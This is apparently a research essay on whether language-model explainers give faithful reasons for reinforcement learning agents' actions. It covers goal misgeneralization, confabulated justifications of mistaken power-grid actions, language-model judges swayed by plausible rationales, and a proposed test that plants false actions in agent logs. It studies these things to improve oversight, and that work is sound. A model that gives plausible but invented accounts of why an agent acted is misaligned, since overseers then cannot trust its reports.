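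Some of the disagreement came from close calls. The named attribute differed from the driver in 42% of cases when two attributes contributed almost equally, but in only 11% when one clearly dominated. The judge did worse in both situations, at 55.3% and 18.8%. This doesn't necessarily mean that the chooser had inside knowledge, because the analysis defined the driver by the option the model picked, and the judge's task didn't include that choice. An observer who knew which option the model picked might do as well as the chooser.

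The estimated driver could be wrong, so Freedman and Toni also changed the options directly. In 314 cases where the named attribute and the estimated driver differed, removing the driver changed the choice 59.2% of the time, while removing the named attribute changed it 36% of the time. The language model's stated reason often had some influence, but the fitted model more often identified an attribute that affected the choice.

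The judge is also a poor stand-in for an explainer of another agent's policy, because it is the same language model that made the choice and its scores may draw on the same preferences. The chooser and the judge might be equally accurate because neither has special access to the cause, or because both draw on what produced the choice. A separate explainer doesn't share the policy's preferences and could do much worse than 61%. Nisbett and Wilson's actors and observers gave similar answers, but equal accuracy doesn't show that the chooser and the judge named the same attributes.

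Agreement between language models can mislead in another way. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own responsiveness with ratings from people and from language model judges. The self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings, although the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.59. This is one trait measured in only 25 models, but it fits the idea that language models share assumptions that people don't. If so, a second language model's agreement with an explanation adds little support for it.

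### What applies to an explainer

Fluency is as weak a sign of access in an explainer as it is in a person. People's reasons sounded the same whether or not they had made the choice they were explaining, and Nisbett and Wilson's observers could produce similar reasons without having made any judgment. An explainer can do the same from general knowledge. Its explanation can be correct, as the observers were about intelligence, without being a report.

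The human detection rates don't apply to the explainer, because they depend on a memory of the choice, which the explainer never had. They also vary a great deal with the instructions, so even for faces there is no single human rate to apply. Vogel ran an online version of the face experiment with 200 people, half of whom knew that some faces would be switched and that their task was to catch the switches. They missed 24% of the switches, while the people who had no warning missed 58%.

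An explainer's detection rate could also fall well outside the human range. It could approach 100% if every false move broke the rules of the environment, or zero if every false move looked normal and nothing else in the record contradicted it. The 13% from the original face experiment is therefore not a baseline for explainers. Catching 40% of false moves wouldn't show that an explainer has more insight than those participants, because its false moves may have been more obvious.

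Trust in the record might keep people from noticing a swap, and it could affect an explainer with no memory of choosing in the same way. Among Vogel's unwarned participants, those who saw their first swap later were less likely to notice it, perhaps because a run of accurate trials had taught them to trust what they saw. An explainer that is told the record is accurate, and asked only why the agent acted, likewise has reason to explain a strange move rather than question it.

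## Can states and actions alone show why a policy acted?

An explainer that didn't make the agent's choices has to work from the record of states and actions, which sometimes isn't enough to determine why the agent acted. When the coin is in cell 7, policy A, which heads for the coin, and policy B, which always moves right, produce the same record. An explainer that sees only this record gets the same input for both policies. Its wording may vary between runs, but it is as likely to give any particular explanation for A as for B.

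This limits the explainer's accuracy, however good the language model is. Suppose it outputs "it wants the coin" with probability q and "it always moves right" otherwise. Its explanation is then correct for A with probability q and for B with probability 1 − q. If it is right about A 90% of the time, it is right about B only 10% of the time.

An explainer can still have high overall accuracy while being wrong about every policy like B. If nineteen out of twenty policies chase coins, as in the earlier example, an explainer that always mentions the coin is right 95% of the time. An explainer could also avoid mistakes by saying that the agent is either heading for the coin or always moving right, which summarizes the record fairly but doesn't explain why this agent moved.

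To tell A and B apart, the coin has to be on the agent's left. If the agent starts in cell 3 and the coin is in cell 1, A moves left and B moves right, so a single move rules out one of them. More runs with the coin in cell 7 don't help, because A and B then make the same moves from every starting cell. Moving the coin to cell 5 doesn't help either if the agent starts in cell 3, since both policies still move right until they reach it. Even if the agent moves left towards a coin in cell 1, it could be following the policy that heads for anything yellow, which behaves just like A until someone puts a different yellow object on the grid.

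### How much more behaviour can settle

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour, have studied this problem formally. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent acts optimally for some reward R attached to the states. R is then consistent with an observed policy π if, for every action a,

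(P_π − Pₐ)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_π and Pₐ are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the agent's expected discounted reward from each state onward. The condition therefore means that switching to another action for one step would never increase this reward. Many rewards usually satisfy it, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all actions equally good.

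Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each does not change what the agent should do. Amin and Singh call the more serious kind "experimental unidentifiability", where two rewards fit the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. In their example, an agent in a walled grid always takes the shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y is too, but less so. Rearranging the walls can show which is true. In one new layout, the agent goes to y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven.

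An experimenter who could redesign the environment at will would need few layouts. Amin and Singh's method pairs off the states and makes the agent choose within each pair, which halves the number of candidates for the most rewarding state each round. With 100 states, finding it takes about seven rounds. By contrast, in their simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, even the best single-layout method gave reward estimates that were off by more than 5 on average for at least one square, on a scale where the highest reward was 10.

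These results depend on the assumption that the agent acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a policy into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions, and prove that the split is never unique, even for someone who knows what the agent would do in every state. Policy A might combine a reward for collecting coins with a planner that maximizes reward, a penalty for collecting coins with a planner that minimizes reward, or no preferences with a planner that follows a fixed table of moves. All three versions make the same moves on every possible grid. Choosing the simplest version doesn't solve the problem, because the last two are about as short to describe as the first.

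Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about human preferences, but their proof covers any fixed policy. How it affects an explainer depends on what the explainer claims. Moving the coin can show whether A's move depends on the coin's position. Saying that A wants the coin also requires assuming that A is reasonably good at getting what it wants. That assumption is sensible for an agent whose training rewarded success, but it comes from knowing how such agents are made, not from the record of A's moves.

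### Agents that learned to go right

Policy B has a well-known real counterpart. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and was the only source of reward. The agents learned to play well. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

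The training levels had very different obstacles and layouts, but the coin was always in the same place relative to the right-hand wall. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end were the same event, so no one could have told from recordings of those levels which one the agent had learned to pursue. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on a mixture of levels, and placing the coin at random in just 2% of them made the agents much more likely to go for it. An agent trained on the mixture and one trained only on the ordinary levels could therefore look much the same on an ordinary level, even though "it wants the coin" would be roughly right only about the first. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

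Even a test level may fail to separate the two explanations, because an agent that always goes right often runs into the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) measured how often this happens with a simple program that ignored the coin and cycled between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The program got the coin 55.5% of the time. An agent trained in the standard way did only 3.63 percentage points better, possibly just because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. An explainer that watched one of these successes would have good reason to mention the coin in its explanation.

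The agent's movement to the right was itself ambiguous at first, since the agent might have been heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept going right.

The same test showed that looking for the agent's reason in another part of the system can be misleading. The training method used a second network, called a critic, to estimate future reward. Its estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and the coin made no noticeable difference to them. An explanation based on the critic would have been that the agent wanted to reach the wall, which was inconsistent with the agent's own moves.

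A real agent has also behaved like Policy A's yellow-seeking rival. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. During training, "it is looking for the line" would have seemed an obvious explanation, and nothing in the agent's recorded states and actions would have contradicted it.

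### Explanations that sound like a person playing

When the record of states and actions fits several reasons, an explainer has to add something that isn't in the record, and early systems did this by design. *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) used the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. People played a version that paused for ten seconds after each move so they could say aloud why they had made it. Software transcribed their remarks, and the players could correct the transcripts.

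The researchers then trained a neural network to translate game states and moves into sentences like the players' remarks. Its input was a string of symbols for the objects on the board, plus the frog's position, latest move and remaining lives. One version of the network received only the area around the frog and produced short reasons, such as "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log". Another received the whole board and produced longer ones. These sentences explained the moves of a reinforcement learning program that produced no language itself.

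The network learned its reasons from people who were playing the game themselves, so nothing in its training connected those reasons with what caused the agent's actions. It would have given the same explanation, or the same spread of explanations, for any two agents that made the same move on the same board, even if their policies differed. Ehsan and colleagues describe the goal as explaining the behaviour as if a human had performed it, and say that their rationales "do not necessarily reveal the true decision making process". They set out to measure plausibility, testing whether people found the rationales human-like, easy to understand and adequate as justification, and whether the rationales gave people confidence in the agent. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), which looks back on this line of work, describes an earlier study in which 53 people watched three agents explain their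 moves in different styles.

Large language models do not need a special collection of players' remarks, because their general training serves the same purpose. *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (2024) claims to be the first empirical study of whether these models can build an understanding of an agent from a record of its behaviour. As in Frogger, the danger is that a model may describe what a sensible player would have been doing, even when the agent was doing something else.

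### A rescue team with known rules

Zhang and colleagues tested this danger directly in a simulated rescue in a twenty-room building. An engineer can clear rubble, a medic can treat victims, and neither can see into rooms the team hasn't explored. The researchers wrote the agents' policies by hand, so they knew the true reason for every move. A rescuing agent deals with rubble and victims as soon as it finds them, a searching agent explores every room first, and a third kind moves in a fixed pattern regardless of what it sees.

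Their explainer uses a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. They built the tree with DAgger, an imitation method that repeatedly lets the tree act, records what the real policy does, and adds those examples to the tree's training data. For each move, the language model receives the path through the tree, meaning the answers that led to the action. Most of the questions are about whether rooms have been explored when the engineer is searching, and about rubble when it is rescuing.

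Zhang and colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones. One replaced the path through the tree with a sample of states and actions from the same agent, and the other gave the model only the current state and action. A human expert scored GPT-4's explanations, twenty for each combination of method and situation. The most informative situations were the ambiguous ones, in which a searching agent and a rescuing agent would make the same move now but different moves next.

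| What GPT-4 received | Rescuing agent: strategy correct | Searching agent: strategy correct | Searching agent: exact destination correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path through the tree | 90% | 90% | 35% |
| Sample of states and actions | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Current state and action only | 70% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4 assumed that the agent was there to rescue people. Without the tree, it never identified a searching agent's strategy in these situations. Its scores of 60% and 70% for rescuing agents are therefore weak evidence of how well it read their behaviour, because the same assumption would have produced those answers. GPT-4 also did poorly without the tree on agents with a fixed pattern. It recognised their strategy 80% of the time with the tree, 5% of the time with sampled behaviour and never with the current move alone. The prompts had told it to explain the network's policy and not to invent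 its own rationale.

People may make the same assumption. An expert wrote the worked examples in the prompts without knowing which policy had produced the move. The paper prints one example that it labels as coming from a searching agent. Three rooms were still unexplored, yet the expert wrote that the engineer was probably heading for the nearest rubble. If the label is right, the expert made the same mistake as GPT-4. The example may even have encouraged GPT-4's mistake, although the prompts with the tree path contained a similar example.

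The zeros have two different causes. With only the current state and action, as on the coin grid, the two strategies called for the same move, so no explainer could be reliably right about both. The sampled behaviour came from the agent itself and could have included moves that revealed the strategy. If it did, GPT-4 failed to use that evidence. The format may have contributed, since the samples were long lists of ones and zeros while the path was in plain English. The prompt with the path also included a warning that the agent might not be making optimal decisions, which the printed prompt for the samples lacked. The experiment therefore shows that the prompt with the path worked much better, but not how much of the improvement came from the tree.

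The tree's success doesn't contradict the argument about the coin grid. The tree is also built from states and actions, but they come from many situations, including ones where searching and rescuing lead to different moves. If the researchers had built a tree for policy A using only grids with the coin in cell 7, it would have had no question about the coin, because the coin's position never varied. The path would have contained only "move right", and an explainer that relied on it would have been wrong about A.

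### Correct predictions and invented facts

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 predict each agent's next move using its own explanation. For searching agents in ambiguous situations, it was right 90% of the time when given the path and 5% when given sampled behaviour. The results for fixed-pattern agents show the gap between decision prediction and decision explanation that Wang describes. Given sampled behaviour, GPT-4 predicted 65% of the next moves but identified the strategy in only 5% of cases, because it detected the agent's repeated movement north and south but not the reason for it. Given the path, it usually identified the strategy but predicted only 40% of the moves, since the path contains little information about what comes after the current move.

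In a further study, 29 people watched recordings of the rescue team and predicted an agent's next move, first without an explanation and then with one. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times higher with explanations based on the path than with no explanation, explanations based on sampled behaviour, or a plain list of the tree's rules, depending on the comparison. Explanations by a human expert gave similar results to the path-based ones, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

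People showed no significant preference for the path-based explanations over the ones based on sampled behaviour, even though the path-based ones had been much more useful for prediction. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but had still rated it as highly or higher because it could have been true of some other agent, which suggests that such readers will accept almost any plausible reason.

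Participants also had to mark anything false or illogical in the explanations, and their marks showed no significant relationship to the actual errors. The odds of a mark were 1.6 times higher when an explanation contained an error, but the margin of uncertainty runs from about 0.3 to 10, so participants may have had no ability to spot errors or a fairly good one. That range is too wide to establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that people can't reliably spot invented facts. The participants were also mostly university students who were new to the game. Still, the study gives developers no reason to think they can safely leave the checking to users.

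Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a good path through the decision tree doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation of the policy, and that the tree doesn't model causes explicitly. Their trees chose the same action as the rescue policies between 83% and 100% of the time, and about 75% to 78% of the time in two other games. The method explains a move only when the tree and the policy agree on it. This removes the most obvious errors, but two systems can choose the same action for different reasons. The hand-written policies were also easy for a decision tree to copy, because "Explore every room, then clear the rubble" is already a short list of rules. A trained network may not follow such simple rules, and then nobody would have the true reason to score the explanation against.

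### Do newer models use the record better?

GPT-4 is several generations old, and some later models make much better use of an agent's behaviour. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) gave four models descriptions of planning problems, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, with a list of the agent's possible goals. The models were then shown between 10% and 100% of the agent's actions and had to pick the most likely goals. An answer counted as correct if the true goal ranked first or tied for first.

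| Recogniser | Correct with 10% of actions | Correct with all actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% |
| Conventional program | 44.8% | 98.8% |

The conventional program counts how many of the steps that each goal requires have already happened. Its 98.8% score shows that the full record nearly always contained the answer. GPT-4o therefore had the evidence it needed to improve but failed to use it, which Gusmão and colleagues attribute to the model's reliance on background assumptions. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, came close to the conventional program. Its lead with few actions is weaker evidence of skill because it named nearly five goals as equally likely on average. A fourth model, Qwen 3.5-9B, often failed to give a usable answer.

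The models also explained their choices, but the explanations didn't always match the scores they had just given. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that none of the possible goals included a certain block when several did. In another, it gave the top score to a wrong goal and justified this by citing two blocks that appeared neither in the observed actions nor in its earlier reasoning.

This task is easier in important ways than explaining a trained policy, because the true goal was always on the list, the agent was carrying out a plan to reach it, and the complete plan achieved it. A CoinRun agent also reaches the coin at the end of every training level, which is why the record is misleading. A better model can close the gap between GPT-4o and the conventional program, but it can't distinguish A from B using a record that is the same for both.

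### Hiding the name of the game

A language model's background knowledge might include the environment itself. Lunar Lander, in which an agent must land a small spacecraft upright between two markers, appears in many tutorials. A model might explain a crash by recalling how such agents usually crash, without drawing much on the flight it was asked to explain. In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) tried to test whether this happens by disguising the game.

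Researchers collected 44 failed landings from the game Lunar Lander and asked GPT-5, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 to explain each one. The usual prompt named the game and gave the craft's position, speed, angle and leg contacts, the engine it fired and the reward for each of the last fifty steps. A disguised version removed every mention of Lunar Lander and reversed the order in which the state appeared. GPT-5 then graded the explanations on six qualities, including correctness, helpfulness and conciseness.

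When Lunar Lander was disguised, the overall quality of the models' explanations held steady or rose slightly, and the explanations became more concise and followed the instructions more closely. This counts against the simplest version of the memory account, in which the models mainly recite what they remember about the game and the disguise should hurt their explanations across the board. Correctness, however, fell for GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 and rose for DeepSeek-R1. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues read this as consistent with the first two models drawing on memory and DeepSeek-R1 relying more on the recorded flight. They also warn that the disguise may not have been enough to keep the models from using what they knew about the game.

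A drop in correctness also has a more ordinary explanation. Knowing that the game is Lunar Lander helps a reader understand what the numbers mean, which is a legitimate use of background knowledge. A person who mistook the craft's angle for its height would also give worse explanations, even if their earlier ones were not recited from memory.

The models had to explain why the agent failed, and the answer is often clear from the record. In the paper's printed example, the craft's tilt grows from about 29 degrees to 118 degrees over the last fifty steps, so "it tipped over" is a good explanation of the crash. But it would be equally good for any policy that fired the same engines at the same moments. The experiment didn't test whether the models could explain why this policy kept firing the main engine as the craft tipped. Disguising the game changed what the models knew about it, but not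 what caused the agent's actions. Showing that explanations depend on that cause would require two policies that act for different reasons.

### What a judging model can establish

Both studies of agents used a language model to judge explanations, but against different references. In a separate part of their work, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rank explanations against the true reason, which they knew because they had written the policies. In the Lunar Lander study, GPT-5 judged correctness against an explanation supplied by a person. One of the researchers also read all the judged explanations and found the scores mostly reasonable. But an explanation can agree with a human observer without agreeing with the policy, and any assumption the observer and the explainer share will raise the score. GPT-5 also graded its own explanations alongside those of other models, and judges tend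 to favour models from their own family. The ranking used by Zhang and colleagues has another weakness, because one explanation always comes first even if all of them are wrong.

Fluent reasons can also make a judge more lenient. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to decide whether answers to questions about images were correct. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanations, but only 29.7% when the same answers came with a plausible justification. They also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%, so the explanations mostly made them more willing to accept any answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so that figure alone would have hidden the problem. Two of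 the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more of the wrong answers when they came with explanations.

Those judges could look at the image, but a judge that sees only the record of an agent's moves has no equivalent way to check the agent's reason. A plausible explanation may therefore sway it even more, though Cai and colleagues didn't test this.

A consistent judge isn't necessarily a good one, either. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested whether judges keep their verdict after an edit that shouldn't matter and change it after a small edit that should. Judges that scored 0.945 on the first test scored only 0.319 on the second. For explanations of a policy, the important edit is replacing the policy while keeping the record the same. A judge that sees "it wants the coin" and the run with the coin in cell 7 will give the same scores whether A or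 B produced the run, because its input hasn't changed. Like the explainer, it can't tell which policy produced the run, and asking several such judges doesn't add any information about the policy.

A judge that sees only the states and actions can check whether an explanation is clear and consistent, and can catch factual errors such as placing the coin in cell 6 or mentioning a victim in an empty room. To judge whether the stated reason caused the agent's action, it needs information that differs between the policies, such as the hand-written rules in the rescue game or, for a trained network, the results of running the policy on new states.

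## How can swapped actions test an explainer?

An experimenter who alters a record of an agent's actions knows which ones were changed, but neither the explainer nor a judge can tell from the record. If the log shows that the agent moved left when its policy had picked right, any reason given for choosing left explains a choice the policy never made. This applies the photograph trick to a policy. The closest experiment so far asked language models to explain actions that looked like mistakes, but it didn't alter any actions.

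### Mistakes on a power grid

In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) built an agent that tracks electricity demand in Germany and raises or lowers generation each hour. The agent keeps an explicit estimate of demand, updates it with each new reading, and plans by scoring every possible action, where a lower score is better. It does not use reinforcement learning. The researchers gave an explainer the old and new estimates, the latest reading, the forecast for the next hour and the action, and asked it to explain the action in one sentence. They tried GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a version of Gemini as the explainer.

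Each explainer was tested on 20 cases in which the agent had acted wrongly. An action counted as wrong if it went against the next change in demand and the agent's own planner had given a better score to an action in the opposite direction. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of the 20 actions (80%), and Gemini justified 19 (95%). With so few cases, the gap could easily be due to chance.

In one case, the agent lowered generation when demand was 49,840 megawatts and the forecast was 50,210. Claude 3 Opus explained that the agent was "anticipating a softer next-hour load relative to current generation". Demand rose to 50,920. The explainer couldn't have known that figure, but the forecast in its prompt was already higher than current demand. The prompt also didn't say how much power the grid was generating, so the explainer had no way to make the comparison it used to justify the action.

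That sentence looks like confabulation, but the overall rates are weaker evidence than they seem. Raval and colleagues asked the explainer to say "why the agent chose" the action, which presupposes a good reason, and to focus on "the practical grid implications, not the math". They acknowledge that this wording encourages agreement and treat their figures as upper bounds. They defend the prompt as the kind companies would really use, so the result is relevant to anyone running such a system. Still, an explainer that followed this prompt might have spotted the mistake if asked a neutral question.

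The researchers also had no record of how they selected the cases, which all came from about eight days of data. They wrote down their exact definition of "wrong" only after running the experiment. That definition is puzzling because they describe the agent as choosing the action with the best score, so it is unclear why it would have passed over a better one. They also didn't measure how often the explainers objected to correct actions. An explainer that objected to a random fifth of all actions would also have justified about 16 of the 20 mistakes. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024, so current models may do better.

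A more basic limitation is that the agent actually chose these actions. An explainer is supposed to give reasons for real mistakes, and its reason may even be correct. An agent that lowers generation before demand rises, for example, may well have expected demand to fall. Raval and colleagues recorded whether the explainer justified the action, but not whether the justification matched what led the planner to choose it. In another test, they gave the agent false demand readings, and none of the 30 resulting explanations mentioned anything unusual.

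### What newer tests cover

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that swaps a reinforcement learning policy's action and then asks a language model to explain it. The closest recent work tests whether explainers understand the environment. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) used a program that works through every reachable state of a small environment and calculates the exact chance of success after each action. They asked language models questions such as which action was best or worst in a state, or whether success was still possible, and graded the answers automatically.

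Across seven environments, Qwen3.5 averaged 85% and Gemma 4 31B 70%, while random answers scored 51%. The small Gemma 3 1B scored 43%. The researchers had picked hard states, and on randomly picked ones the small model did about as well as chance.

"It always moves right" is a faithful explanation of policy B, and an explainer can work it out from B's moves without knowing which move is best. So Gross and Spieker go too far when they argue that a model that fails their questions about the best action in an environment can't faithfully explain any policy there. Their questions would still be useful before a swap test, because an explainer that can't tell a good move from a bad one may accept a foolish foil because it doesn't understand the game. In Frozen Lake, a game where an agent crosses slippery ice dotted with holes, both of the larger models found the best action in only 55% of the hard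 states.

Most experiments that do change a choice, including Wu's, have involved language models explaining themselves. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) altered a model's internal activity to flip its decision about whether to call an external tool, and the reasoning the model then wrote often justified the flipped decision instead of resisting it. But the altered model also wrote the reasoning, so the alteration could have shaped that reasoning directly. With a separate explainer, an experimenter can change the agent's action and leave the explainer untouched.

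### Known policies and chosen foils

A swap test for explainers could combine methods that researchers have already used separately. Nobody has run the test proposed below.

The test starts with policies whose causes are known, like the hand-written ones Zhang and colleagues used for their rescue team. Policy B would work with one change. Because it never moves left, every left move in its record would be false, and an experimenter couldn't tell whether an explainer was flagging false moves or just unusual ones. So suppose a looser version of B moves right 90% of the time and left 10%, wherever the coin is. Its record then contains some real left moves.

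While the policy runs, the experimenter logs the probability of every action in every state. These probabilities show how believable each foil is. In a similar test, *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) gave a language model a made-up "previous answer" to a moral dilemma and asked it to justify that answer. The false answer came from those the model sometimes gave, excluding its most common one and any with a probability of 0.0001 or less. For a policy, it would be better to compare foils across the whole range of probabilities, since an action with a probability of 0.4 should be much harder to catch than one with a probability of 0.001.

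Some policies don't produce probabilities. The agents that Suntharamoorthy and colleagues studied estimate a value for each action and take the highest-valued one. An experimenter can log those values instead and use the gap between the foil's value and the chosen action's value as a rough guide.

Every altered trial needs a matching unaltered trial with the same state, earlier moves and wording. Wu ran similar control trials with language models, keeping the wording of the false statement but naming the correct choice, so that any difference in the answers would come from the false choice and not from being asked again. Each trial should also start a new conversation, because an explainer that detects one false record may become more likely to question the others. The prompt should not comment on the log's accuracy.

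The experimenter asks about anything odd only after the explainer has given its explanation, because a direct question such as "Was this action altered?" can give misleading results. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected signals into the internal activity of a small Llama model and asked it whether it detected anything. The injection made the model more likely to say yes to any question, so it appeared to detect the signals. It did much better when asked which of ten sentences had received the injection, a task where a bias toward yes could not help. Its accuracy reached up to 88%, compared with 10% for guessing.

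After the explanation, the experimenter could ask an open question ("Is there anything in this record you would want to check?"), then a yes-or-no question, and finally show ten moves and ask which one is false. The experimenter should count the answers to each question separately, since a pointed question may prompt objections the explainer would never have raised on its own. It would also help to put the later questions to a copy of the explainer that hasn't written an explanation, in case writing one makes the first copy less likely to contradict it.

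### A false log and a forced move

An experimenter can put a foil into a record in two ways, which test different abilities. Suppose the agent is in cell 3, the coin is in cell 7 and the policy picks right. In relabelling, the agent moves to cell 4 as usual, and the experimenter changes only the logged action, to "left". In an executed perturbation, the experimenter overrides the policy and moves the agent left, so the action is logged as "left" and the agent is in cell 2. Relabelling resembles a logging fault, and an executed perturbation resembles a fault in a robot's motors or an operator grabbing the controls.

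An explainer can catch the relabelled move because the next state contradicts it, which requires knowing the grid's rules but nothing about the policy. The next state is consistent with the forced move, so the only clue is that this agent rarely moves left. To catch it, an explainer has to know something about how the agent usually behaves. An explainer that catches relabelled moves but accepts forced ones is good at checking logs, which is useful but is little evidence that it understands the policy.

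If the record stops before the next state, both methods show the explainer the same thing, an agent in cell 3 that moves left. Adding the next state to some trials would therefore show how much of the explainer's success depends on spotting contradictions.

Relabelling an action doesn't always produce a contradiction, though. In one of the Frozen Lake failures that Suntharamoorthy and colleagues gave to their explainers, the agent moves right and lands in a hole. On the ice, an agent can slip at right angles to the direction it chose. If the action were relabelled "down", the false record would still be possible, because the agent could have slipped to the right. Relabelling it "left" would produce a contradiction, because an agent that chose left can't slip to the right.

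Small physical effects can also be invisible to the explainer. In *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026), researchers ran a particle simulation with its original commands and again with shuffled ones, then compared the next images. The particles had moved differently, but 41.5% of the image pairs were identical. About a third were still identical after five steps. An explainer relying on those identical images could not have caught the false command. So before the test, the experimenter should run both the real action and the false one from the same state and compare what the explainer would see. If nothing visible differs, a miss shouldn't count as a failure to check the log.

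Research on explainable reinforcement learning already uses altered actions. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) added small random shifts to the actions of trained policies before the agents executed them, in tasks that included robot table tennis. They measured how the shifts changed the total reward, which showed what makes a policy succeed or fail. No language model had to explain the shifted actions, but the same software could produce forced moves for one to explain.

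The looser version of B sometimes moves left by itself, and no explainer could tell that from a forced left move, because the records look the same. Showing what the agent did afterwards wouldn't help, because its choices don't depend on its earlier moves. The best answer in both cases is that moving left is unusual for this agent, and the experimenter should give credit for saying so.

The opposite swap checks the test itself. Occasionally, the policy picks left and the experimenter makes the agent move right, which leaves an ordinary record. Explainers should flag these moves no more often than real right moves. If they flag them more often, something other than the move must be revealing the swap, such as a difference in how the software formats altered entries.

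The prompt can also introduce a false statement. If the agent was forced to move left, asking why it "moved" left is accurate, but asking why it "chose" left, as the power grid prompt did, falsely implies that it made that choice.

### Typical moves and sensible moves

An explainer may flag a move because it doesn't fit the policy or because it is a bad move. The difference matters because someone who has never seen the agent can often spot a bad move. To separate the two reasons, the test has to vary whether the action is typical of this policy independently of whether it is sensible for the task.

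The logged probabilities show which moves are typical, but whether a move is sensible depends on the return. With the agent in cell 3 and the coin in cell 7, moving left before heading for the coin takes two extra moves and cuts the return from 0.729 to 0.9⁵, or about 0.590, so left is the worse move. The measure Gross and Spieker used wouldn't detect this difference, because it doesn't discount later rewards. It depends only on whether the agent can still reach the goal, which is possible from cell 2.

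Policy B gives examples of all four combinations on the coin grid. The agent starts in cell 3 in each row of the table. The last two columns show which moves an explainer would object to if it judged only by the task or only by the policy.

| Coin and move shown | Typical of B? | Sensible for the task? | Objects if judging by the task | Objects if judging by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in cell 7, moves right | Yes | Yes | No | No |
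| Coin in cell 1, moves right | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Coin in cell 1, moves left | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coin in cell 7, moves left | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The two middle rows are the most useful. When the coin is in cell 1, a left move looks reasonable, and an explainer that assumes every agent is trying to reach the coin will accept it. Only an explainer that has learned how B behaves will flag it as unusual. The explainer that makes the assumption will also object when B moves right, away from the coin, although B does this nine times out of ten. GPT-4 made this kind of assumption about the rescue team when it mistook searching agents for rescuers.

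A test that used only foolish foils would fill the bottom row and leave out the one above it. An explainer could then have a very high detection rate without any information about the policy. The power grid cases have a similar problem. All of them were mistakes by the researchers' definition, but nobody reported whether such mistakes were typical of the agent. An explainer that objected to one might have done so because it could predict the agent's behavior well, or only because the forecast was going up.

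Policy A can't separate the two factors because its typical moves are also the sensible ones. The same is true of any policy that has learned its task well, so the test needs policies with a known quirk. The CoinRun agents that keep moving right and ignore the coin are good candidates. Nobody wrote their rule by hand, so an experimenter would first have to confirm it with state edits.

### Earlier behaviour and the wording of the question

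An explainer should object to B's left move towards a coin in cell 1 only if B's earlier moves give it reason to. If it has seen only the left move, a confident objection is a guess. Ten earlier moves with the coin in cell 7 wouldn't help, because they don't distinguish B from an agent that follows the coin. Ten with the coin in cell 1, nearly all to the right, would be good evidence that the left move is unusual for B, and an explainer that raises no concern after seeing them has ignored that evidence.

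The number of earlier moves therefore matters less than where the coin was when the agent made them. The experimenter can show ten moves in both of the longer versions and change only the coin's position, which also keeps the prompts about the same length. Length alone can affect the explanations. When Suntharamoorthy and colleagues added the game's official documentation to their prompts, the explanations scored lower on average, mainly because they followed the instructions less closely and were less concise. Llama 3.2's explanations became more correct, but those of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 became less so.

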